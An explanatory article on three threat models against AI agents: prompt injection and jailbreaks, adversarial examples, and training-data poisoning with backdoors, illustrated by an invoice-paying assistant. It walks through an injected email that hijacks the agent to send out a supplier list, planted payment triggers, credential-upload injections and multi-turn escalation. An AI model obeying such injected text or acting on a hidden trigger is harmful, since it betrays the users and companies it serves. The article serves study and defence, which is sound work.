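# Instruction-level attacks on AI agents, adversarial examples and data poisoning: how the three threat models differ

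## What are the three threat models?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as searching files, answering email, running code or paying bills. An attacker who controls part of what an agent reads, or part of its model's training data, can steer what the agent does. Security researchers distinguish three ways of doing this. In an *instruction-level attack*, the attacker writes text that the model acts on as an order, although the attacker has no authority to give one. An *adversarial example* is an input, most often an image, that the attacker has altered slightly so that the model misreads it. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants material in the training data before the model is released, so that the finished model misbehaves in the way the attacker planned.

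Adversarial examples and data poisoning are older than today's chatbots. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, traces the field back more than fifteen years, to machine-learning tools in cybersecurity. Much of the literature on adversarial examples grew out of work on image classifiers from around 2014. Instruction-level attacks arrived with language models, because they need a system that follows instructions in plain language.

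### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network that receives text (and often images) and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, then turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning and other post-training on smaller, more selective collections. After release, the weights usually stay fixed, and whatever varies from one use to the next enters through the *context*, which is all the input the model receives at one step.

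Each piece of the context carries a label, its *role*, that identifies its source. The application developer writes the system prompt, which sets out the job and the rules. The user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies and any tool results follow. Roles are supposed to carry authority, so the model should treat a tool result as information, not as a command. But the labels are only more text in the same stream, and models don't always respect them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets a visitor type text into a form and have the database run it as a command.

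A model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request with the name of a function and its arguments. The surrounding program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and prompts the model again. This loop runs until the model writes an answer without a tool call.

Suppose an assistant reads a small company's email and pays its invoices. The developer's system prompt contains a *tool-use policy*, the rules on which tools the agent may call and when. Under this policy, the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list and must ask the bookkeeper before any payment above 5,000 euros. On Friday the bookkeeper types a request to pay the invoices that arrived this week. The model calls the mailbox search, and the program returns three emails. The model opens an attachment, a scanned invoice, and the program adds the image to the context. The model then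 calls the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount, and reports back. When it makes the payment call, everything it has read was written by outsiders, except for a paragraph from the developer and one sentence from the bookkeeper.

### What a threat model states

A *threat model* specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and when in the system's life the attack happens. Without one, a claim that an agent is secure has no definite meaning, because some attacker is always powerful enough to defeat it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began their defence by specifying the exact set of changes an attacker may make to an input, before training any model.

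Cinà and colleagues sort attackers' aims by the kind of damage. An attacker who gets the invoice assistant to make one false payment while everything else runs normally violates integrity. Jamming the assistant so that no invoices go out is an attack on availability, and extracting the supplier list is an attack on privacy. Attackers also differ in knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. This is often unrealistic, but it gives a worst case to test a defence against. A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, and either probes the system with queries or builds a stand-in model and hopes that an attack prepared on it also works on the real one.

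For what an attacker can change, Vassilev and colleagues give four capabilities:

- **Training data control.** The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples. Data poisoning needs this.
- **Query access.** The attacker can send inputs to the model, as any user can. Direct prompt injection, in which the user writes the offending instruction, needs no more.
- **Resource control.** The attacker can modify documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while it works. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives inside such material, depends on it.
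- **Model control.** The attacker can change the weights, through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer has released them. With this capability an attacker can hand out a sabotaged model, or strip a model of its refusals.

For the invoice assistant, anyone who knows the company's email address has some resource control. The list of capabilities has no separate entry for adversarial examples. An altered scan and an email with a false instruction reach the assistant by the same route, and their senders need the same capability. They differ in how they affect the model, which the list does not cover.

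### Adversarial examples

Write x for an input, y for the correct answer and θ for the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training looks for weights that make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change δ to the input that makes the loss large. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker solves

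maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where S is the set of permitted changes. For images, a common choice of S lets every pixel move by at most some small amount ε. The bound stands in for "a person would not notice", and Mądry and colleagues say themselves that better measures of what looks similar to people remain to be worked out.

Changes too small to notice can add up to a different answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how this happens in a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, so 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The image scores +1.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five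 of the 255 steps between black and white. If every pixel has room to move that far, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights reduces the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, which changes the predicted class.

The best plan is to darken every pixel whose weight is positive and lighten every pixel whose weight is negative, each by the full 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so ten thousand of them lower it by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, which flips the class. In general the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the limit on each pixel's change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed.

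Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing here. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as under the deliberate attack. That is why a model can cope well with grainy scans and still fail against such an attack. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, and it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of their adversarial examples, about as many as a network without that training.

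For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead of fixed weights to find the direction in which moving each pixel makes the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel one step of size ε in that direction. With ε at 0.25, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% on a standard set of handwritten digits. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Mądry and colleagues use a stronger version that takes many small steps and returns the image to the permitted set after each one.

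Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption and reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually do not share a linear region of the network. The network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear model, but it gives only an intuition about how small changes accumulate in a deep one.

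Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, which the sender of an invoice will not have for a commercial model. But the attacker can prepare the adversarial example on a freely available model instead, because the same example often fools models with different designs and different training data.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning reverses the order of play. The attacker moves first and chooses a set of poison samples P. The developer, unaware, adds P to the clean data D and trains as usual:

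the developer finds θ(P), the weights that minimise the training loss on D ∪ P;

the attacker chooses P to minimise J(θ(P)),

where J is the attacker's own loss, small when the finished model does what the attacker wants. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, since one optimisation sits inside another. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats it as the general form of data poisoning, with most practical methods as shortcuts to a solution. It is hard to solve head-on, because judging a single candidate for P means training a model on it. Early attacks picked simple models for which the inner problem has an exact answer. Later ones simulate some steps of the training and work backwards through them.

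The choice of J separates the kinds of poisoning that Cinà and colleagues describe. In indiscriminate poisoning the attacker wants as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning the aim is an error on a few particular inputs. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and its J has two parts, which *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) spells out:

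J = (loss against the normal answers on clean inputs) + (loss against the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger).

The first term makes a backdoor hard to find. The attacker wants the model to perform its intended task well, because a model that passes its tests gets deployed.

Poison with no trigger does show up in a model's general quality, though perhaps only faintly. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that under smooth conditions the damage to clean performance grows with the square of the poisoned fraction, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their own language-model training runs, however, the damage grew as a non-integer power of the fraction, and that power changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but influential examples in the data are responsible. They did not measure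 whether a backdoor works, and an attacker needs surprisingly little poison to make one work.

### How much poison does it take?

Until late 2025, most researchers measured the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Large models therefore seemed harder to poison, since even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gave reason to count documents instead. The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest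 read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With some extra runs on half and double the data, and three repetitions of everything, they trained 72 models.

Every poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues designed the documents to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

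The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more for a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The 250-document figure has been applied more broadly than the evidence supports. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the post-training that every commercial model goes through, or whether an agent could learn a harmful *action* this way. In a separate test with a backdoor that switches the output language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In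 its own account of the study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that planting gibberish with 250 documents does not show that 250 would be enough to plant a complex data-theft routine in a frontier model.

Anthropic had remarked that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into a training set, not the number of pages, since anyone sure of getting one in could simply make it longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages. The team scanned about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They simulated the remaining steps to avoid planting anything on live sites. About 72% of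 the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, so an attempt on any given page would succeed about 0.13% of the time. To land 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated posting. This estimate may not hold for the gibberish attack, because some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison, while about two-thirds of planted false claims came through.

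Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make agents take harmful actions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor survived even though the post-training data was entirely clean. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string that someone had to insert into text the agent would read. The agents never issued the command on ordinary command-line tasks.

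To get the 92.7% figure, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. That is a fair measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but it is well above the risk in any single attempt. The lowest dose they tried was 2,500 poisoned documents. In a single training run at that dose, the rare-string backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts. The main experiments used 200 times that dose, or roughly half a million documents. An attacker may need far more than 250 poisoned documents to make an agent take an action and keep taking it after post-training.

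It is unsettled whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15%. The two findings may both be right, because Hu's team planted a fixed command behind a trigger and Graf's team planted a general preference. Neither team trained a model close to the size of a commercial one.

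Adding clean data can make poisoned data take effect instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without that instruction. A copy fine-tuned on all the lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

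They attribute the effect to contrast. If every training example has both the number task and the name, the model has no way to learn which of the two goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples of the same task without the name teach it that the trait goes with the name. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary, and unrelated clean data does not produce the effect. Contrast may also be part of the reason why more clean data changed so little in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. They always matched their poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals without the trigger, so the contrast was there from the start. A batch of data can therefore look harmless when a developer tests it by itself and still plant a backdoor once it is combined with the rest.

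### The three attacks in one notation

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, a paper on defending agents, write an agent's tool call as a function of what it has read. With the weights added, so that poisoning fits in too, the formula is

a = A(θ; s, u, h, c).

Here a is the action, θ the weights, s the system prompt, u the user's request, h the history of earlier calls and results, and c the content the agent has just retrieved. On a normal Friday, s holds the payment rules, u is the bookkeeper's request, c is an email and its invoice, and a is a correct payment. Each attack changes a different part.

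**The altered invoice.** A dishonest supplier on the approved list sends a scanned invoice that any person would read as 480 euros. Small changes to the pixels make the model read it as 4,800 euros. This amount is under the 5,000-euro limit, so the assistant pays without asking.

a′ = A(θ; s, u, h, c + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The plus sign is ordinary addition, number by number. The model follows its rules faithfully and applies them to the wrong amount.

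An outsider emails an invoice for 9,000 euros in the name of an approved supplier. In the covering text, the outsider poses as the user, the bookkeeper, and approves the payment.

a′ = A(θ; s, u, h, c ⊕ i)

Ying and colleagues use the symbol ⊕ for injection, meaning that the attacker has added content, here the instruction i. The model processes the words correctly but treats text from the mailbox as if it had the user's authority. If the attacker is the user, the instruction is added to the request instead, and the formula becomes A(θ; s, u ⊕ i, h, c). In both versions, Ying and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the model, the system prompt or the tools.

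**The planted trigger** The company that sells the assistant fine-tuned it on thousands of past invoices and records of how they were handled. A contractor who helped prepare that data secretly added examples in which the assistant immediately pays any invoice with a certain reference phrase at the bottom, whatever the amount. Months after release, an invoice for 9,000 euros arrives with that phrase on it.

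a′ = A(θ(P); s, u, h, c ⊕ p), where θ(P) are the weights after training on D ∪ P

The trigger p gives no order and makes no claim about who is speaking. To a model with clean weights, it would be a meaningless phrase. The attacker must poison the training data and then get the trigger into the mailbox. Some triggers occur on their own, like the file paths in the study by Hu and colleagues, and then the attacker only needs to poison the training data.

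These cases look much alike from the outside, because the bank statement shows a payment and the agent's log shows a well-formed call to the payment tool. An investigator could learn more by rerunning the same step with one part changed. If a fresh scan of the paper invoice gives the right amount, the pixels in the original image caused the error. Deleting the covering text would stop the false approval. But deleting the reference phrase would also stop the backdoor payment, so the company may mistake a backdoor for an injection, block the sender and investigate no further. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to run the unaltered email through a version of the model from before the suspect training, which few companies that buy an assistant have.

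The attackers also need to know different things. Whoever alters the scan needs the model's gradients or a good substitute. Whoever sends the false email only needs to guess what the assistant does and whom it obeys. The contractor needs no access to the finished model and may not know which customers will use it, but has to act long before there is anything to steal.

| | Instruction-level attack | Adversarial example | Data poisoning with a backdoor |
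|---|---|---|---|
| **In the example** | Email that poses as the bookkeeper | Altered scan of an invoice | Trigger planted in fine-tuning data |
| **When it happens** | While the agent is working | While the agent is working | During training; the trigger appears later |
| **What it changes** | The text in c or u, and through it the goal, speaker or rule the model acts on | The numerical values of an input in c, and through them what the model perceives | The weights θ |
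| **What it leaves intact** | The weights, the system prompt and the model's grasp of the words | The weights, the system prompt and what a person sees in the image | The system prompt, the user's request and behaviour on inputs without the trigger |
| **How long it lasts** | As long as the text stays in the context; longer if the agent copies it into stored memory | One reading at a time, whenever a susceptible model opens the file | As long as the weights stay in use, possibly also in models fine-tuned from them |
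| **What removes it** | Deleting the text from the context, the history and any stored memory | Discarding the file and getting the figures from another source | Returning to clean weights or retraining without the poison; further clean training weakens some backdoors and leaves others in place |

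## How does an instruction-level attack redirect an agent?

An instruction-level attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text and can mistake data for instructions, even when nobody is attacking. In a harmless example from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up Phi-3, a small open model, as an email client and told it never to act on requests inside emails. They then asked it to summarize some messages, one of which asked the recipient to confirm by email for a team-building event. The model called the email tool to send the confirmation.

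Older computer systems separate instructions from data by design. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block anything stored there from running. A database can receive a command with blanks separately from the user's text, so the text can only fill in the blanks. A language model has only role labels to separate the two, and how much they affect its behavior depends on its training.

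### Who attacks, and who suffers

Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a blog post about examples published by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Applications at the time built prompts by appending the user's text to the developer's, and Willison identified this as the cause, comparing it to SQL injection. He wanted an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed.

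Two months after Willison's post, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) described two aims in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to do something other than its job, and in prompt leaking, to reveal the developer's instructions. They considered 35 kinds of application, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), and the hijacking goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase.

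In these early cases the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect* prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. Here the attacker is a third party who only plants text for the application to retrieve, and the user is often the victim, as Vassilev and colleagues point out in their taxonomy for NIST (2025).

A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer has restricted. Willison (2024) objected to people calling this prompt injection, which by his definition requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model. Persuading a bare chatbot to give forbidden chemistry advice is therefore a jailbreak but not an injection. If a dishonest bookkeeper persuades the invoice assistant to ignore its 5,000-euro limit, that is prompt injection. It doesn't involve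 bypassing a safety filter, because model developers don't forbid paying invoices.

| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the text** | The user | An outsider | The user |
| **Where it enters** | The user's message | An email, web page or other tool result | The user's message |
| **What it overrides** | The application developer's instructions | The user's request or the developer's instructions | The model developer's limits on output |
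| **Who usually suffers** | The company that runs the application | The user | People the user harms with the output |

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks", and notes that an outsider can put a jailbreak inside an indirect injection. The distinction still matters for defence, because refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests. An injection may instead ask an agent to forward an email, which is ordinary office work and is an attack only because of who requested it. Zverev and colleagues conclude that this kind of safety training does not address the problem.

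Ying and colleagues measured how often direct and indirect injection succeed without a defence. Direct injection, tested on simple language tasks, succeeded in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the phrasing. They tested indirect injection on 629 cases from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Six of seven phrasings succeeded between 2% and 4% of the time, and the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. The gap between the direct and indirect results is hard to interpret because the tasks were different. The gap within AgentDojo is more informative because it came from the phrasing around the planted task. The attacker chooses that phrasing, so the 45% rate matters most to a defender.

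### What the attacker's text changes

The text can work on the goal the agent pursues, on its sense of who is speaking, or on the rules for its tools.

Suppose an outsider attacks the invoice assistant's goal by emailing it a request to collect last year's contracts and send them to an outside address. NIST points out that a hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it. If the new task replaces the old one, no payments go out and the bookkeeper will soon ask why. If the agent does both, the bookkeeper receives the expected report, and the only trace is one extra email in the log. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will therefore add a task, while one who only wants to cause disruption can give the agent a long, pointless job to finish first.

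The outsider who posed as the bookkeeper in the covering text on the 9,000-euro invoice was attacking the role boundary. An attacker can also imitate the model. An email might include a note, written like the assistant's own reasoning, that it has already checked the new bank details. If the model mistakes the note for its own, it may treat the check as done and skip it.

An attack on the tool-use policy presents a forbidden call as a required step. For example, if an assistant may not change a supplier's bank details, an attacker can write in the small print of an invoice that company procedure requires this change before any payment. The goal is still the bookkeeper's, and nobody has been impersonated, but the model now treats the forbidden tool as necessary to reach that goal. An attacker can also do the reverse. NIST lists injections that disable a service by telling the model it may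 not use a tool it needs. Sometimes the model chooses the correct tool and the attack changes only an argument. In an example from Ying and colleagues, a user asks an agent to message a particular person, and the injection leaves the email tool in place but substitutes another recipient.

Unlike the other two targets, the role boundary is mostly a means to an end. An attacker poses as the bookkeeper mainly to gain the bookkeeper's authority to set goals and approve exceptions. Ying and colleagues' auditing program reflects this. For each proposed tool call, it checks whether the system prompt permits the tool, whether the call serves a goal the user set, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. It doesn't check who was speaking, because it never receives the raw email.

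### One hijack through the loop

On Friday the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices. An outsider who wants the supplier list has sent an email.

1. The model reads the system prompt and the request, and calls the mailbox search. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
2. The program returns three emails under the tool label. In one of them, below a plausible invoice, the outsider has written a paragraph in the bookkeeper's manner. It presents sending the supplier list to an external auditor as a step that must come before payment.
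3. The model calls the supplier database. This looks routine in the log, since the assistant has to consult the approved list anyway.
4. The program adds the list to the context. The model now has both the list and an address to send it to, and it calls the email tool. The program confirms that the call is well formed and carries it out.
5. The model pays the genuine invoices and reports that it has finished.

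The outsider did nothing after sending the email. One paragraph in it introduced a new goal, a false claim to the bookkeeper's authority and a made-up rule. Each call made sense given what the model had accepted by then. The harm happened in step 4, two model calls after the search that retrieved the text. If the agent had had no email tool, the same paragraph could at most have led to a strange sentence in the final report.

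The notation from the previous section shows why the text keeps its effect. After each step t, the program extends the history h with the content c that the model has just read and the action a that it has just taken:

h_t = h_{t−1} followed by c_t and a_t.

If the injected instruction i arrives in c_2, it is part of h_2 and stays in every later history unless the program trims old results. A model that does not follow the instruction at one step receives it again at the next, along with any actions it has taken since. An attacker can exploit this by spreading an attack over several turns.

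### Measuring the separation

If the weakness is that models confuse instructions with data, it should be possible to measure how much. Zverev and colleagues treat a model as a function g(s, d) that takes an instruction s and some data d and returns a probability distribution over outputs. They add a small extra task x, the *probe*, to the data in one run and to the instruction in another. The separation score is the average difference between the results:

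sep(g) = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ),

where D is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. A model that never takes orders from its data would behave very differently in the two runs and score high. A model that simply joins its two inputs receives s + x + d both times, so the outputs match and the score is exactly 0.

Nobody can compute this score directly because there are far too many possible outputs. The practical version uses a *witness*, a word that should appear only if the model carries out the probe. In one test item, the model has to judge whether a text about a failed product launch is positive or negative, and the text ends with a request for the name for a group of crows. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has carried out the request. Among the probes that the model carries out as instructions, the score is the share that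 it ignores when they are in the data. Suppose a model's answer contains "murder" in 800 of 1,000 trials when the request is among its instructions, and in 600 of those 800 when the request is in the data. Its separation score is (800 − 600) / 800, or 25%.

Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 such items. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, scored highest, but it carried out the probe only 37% of the time even when the probe was given as an instruction. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models score well because they struggle to do two tasks at once. If so, part of the apparent separation is due to limited ability.

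These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The models had no dedicated input for data, so the team put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. When the prompt stated explicitly which block to obey, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test items. Even then, it carried out hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, but *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on separating instructions from data, uses the same protocol. Because the probes are harmless questions, the score measures confusion and is weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker.

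### Role confusion

A model may get a low separation score because it fails to register where a piece of text came from, or because it registers the source and obeys the text anyway. Its outputs alone can't show which explanation is correct. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines models' internals and argues for the first: models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and the label marking its source has little effect.

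At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state h. A *linear probe* (unrelated to the probes of Zverev's team) is a simple classifier that tries to read some property off that list. Ye and colleagues trained theirs to recognise five roles: system, user, tool, the assistant's answer and the assistant's private reasoning. The probability it assigns to the user role is

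userness = exp(w_user · h + b_user) / Σ_r exp(w_r · h + b_r),

where the sum runs over the roles and the weights w and offsets b come from training.

Ordinary conversations would make bad training data because text with a user label also sounds like a user, and a classifier could learn either cue. So the team took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each one in all five labels in turn. Since the copies of a passage differed only in their labels, the classifier could learn only each label's effect on the hidden states.

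The team then tried the detector on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With correct labels, the user's text averaged 74% userness, and the assistant's answers averaged 96% on the equivalent "assistantness" score. With every label removed, the scores were 75% and 92%. The detector was trained only on labels but gave similar scores without them, which suggests that the model represents "labelled as a user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way. When the team wrapped the whole conversation in user labels, the assistant's answers still scored 92% assistantness and only 1% userness.

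To imitate an indirect injection, researchers took 200 conversations and put the user's text under a tool label. If models identified the source of text by its label, userness should have dropped to around zero.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under a tool label | "Toolness" under a tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
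| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the relabelled conversations. A real injection is less clear-cut, because the attacker's command sits in the middle of a web page or an email. In a separate set of 100 attacks on an agent, the planted commands averaged 51% userness and 33% toolness, so the models still leaned towards wrongly attributing them to the user, but by much less.

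Ye and colleagues next tested whether confusion predicts an attack's success. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and asked it to summarise a Wikipedia page. Each page contained the same hidden command to upload a file of credentials, presented in one of 212 ways that varied the stated source and the formatting. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the highest. They scored userness only on the words of the command, which never changed, so the differences came from the surrounding text.

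Wrappings that name the user may simply be more persuasive and also happen to score higher on userness, so the team fitted a logistic regression that included the role each wrapping declared. The coefficient on userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. Among wrappings that declared the same role, ten percentage points more userness multiplied the odds of success by about e^0.6, or 1.8. In the team's other attack, rewording that kept the argument but removed the stylistic markers of the imitated role cut success from 61% to 10%.

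The developer's own rules may also lose authority because of where they appear. Gpt-oss-20b identified system text mainly by its position. Text at the very start of the context registered as system text even without a label, while a properly labelled system prompt inserted 100 tokens in received a system-role score of only about 5%. Ye and colleagues also gave the model 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, and compared the two role scores to predict which instruction it would follow. The predictions scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the invoice assistant behaves similarly, a payment limit near the end of a long system prompt may carry less authority than its developer intended. The team tested the effect of position on only one model and warns that training on system prompts varies widely.

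The evidence for role confusion is good but narrow. The probe experiments cover four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial systems, and a linear probe can find a role only if the model represents it as a direction in its hidden states. The jump from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, which is unusually easy to attack. In a test of ordinary injections on a set of OpenAI models from 2025, with a warning in the user's prompt, gpt-oss-20b followed the injected instructions 26% of the time and the others at most 2%. The others included gpt-oss-120b, whose userness under a tool label was almost the same as gpt-oss-20b's, so confusion about the speaker cannot be enough on its own to make an attack work.

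Ye and colleagues propose that a model can resist a known attack by recognising its wording, without registering who wrote it. On this view, a low success rate for familiar injections is weak evidence that new ones will fail, and training a model to rank instructions by role helps only if it changes how the model represents roles.

Ying and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often identify an injection when asked directly, but still acted on injected instructions while using tools. This looks more like recognising the source and obeying anyway than mistaking the source for the user, although a model could also identify injections by recognising familiar wording. A more decisive experiment would change userness inside the model without changing the text, and test whether obedience changes too. Ye and colleagues always changed the text, so something else about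 the wording could have affected both userness and the attack's success.

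## What changes when the attacker has several turns?

The outsider who hijacked the invoice assistant wrote one email and did nothing more, but a dishonest bookkeeper attacking the same assistant reads each answer before deciding what to type next.

### A fixed input and a strategy

A one-shot attacker picks an input i before the agent starts work and solves

maximise P(success | i) over all inputs i.

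An altered scan fits the same form, with the pixel change δ in place of i. An interactive attacker picks a *strategy* σ, a rule that chooses each message from everything that has happened so far. If m_t is the attacker's message at turn t and r_t is the agent's reply, then

m_t = σ(m_1, r_1, …, m_{t−1}, r_{t−1}),

and the attacker maximises P(success within T turns | σ) over all strategies σ.

A script written in advance is a strategy that ignores the agent's replies. The best strategy therefore does at least as well as the best script of the same length, and there are many more strategies than scripts. Suppose the attacker has ten possible messages and the agent either refuses or complies. Over three turns, there are 10³ = 1,000 scripts. A strategy needs an opening message, a second message for each of the two possible replies, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of replies.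 That makes seven choices, so there are 10⁷ (ten million) strategies. A developer who tests an agent against a fixed list of attacks covers only scripts.

The attacker can be the user or an outsider. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, also allows for a hostile outsider who replaces some of the agent's observations during a run.

### What the replies are worth

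Suppose the dishonest bookkeeper wants to pay a company that is not on the approved list. When the assistant first refuses, it will probably mention the list, so the bookkeeper learns which rule to work on. The bookkeeper can then ask for something smaller, such as agreement that a supplier with a new name is still the same supplier. After that, the bookkeeper can change the stated goal in steps, from checking an invoice to drafting a payment to sending it. The assistant's earlier agreement stays in the history h and supports each new request, so the bookkeeper doesn't need to forge a note in the assistant's voice.

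Russinovich, Salem and Eldan automated this kind of gradual escalation in 2024 with a jailbreak they called Crescendo. The individual messages may reveal little about the attack. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, includes prompts that look benign alone but work as attacks when sent in sequence, which is a problem for any filter that reads one message at a time.

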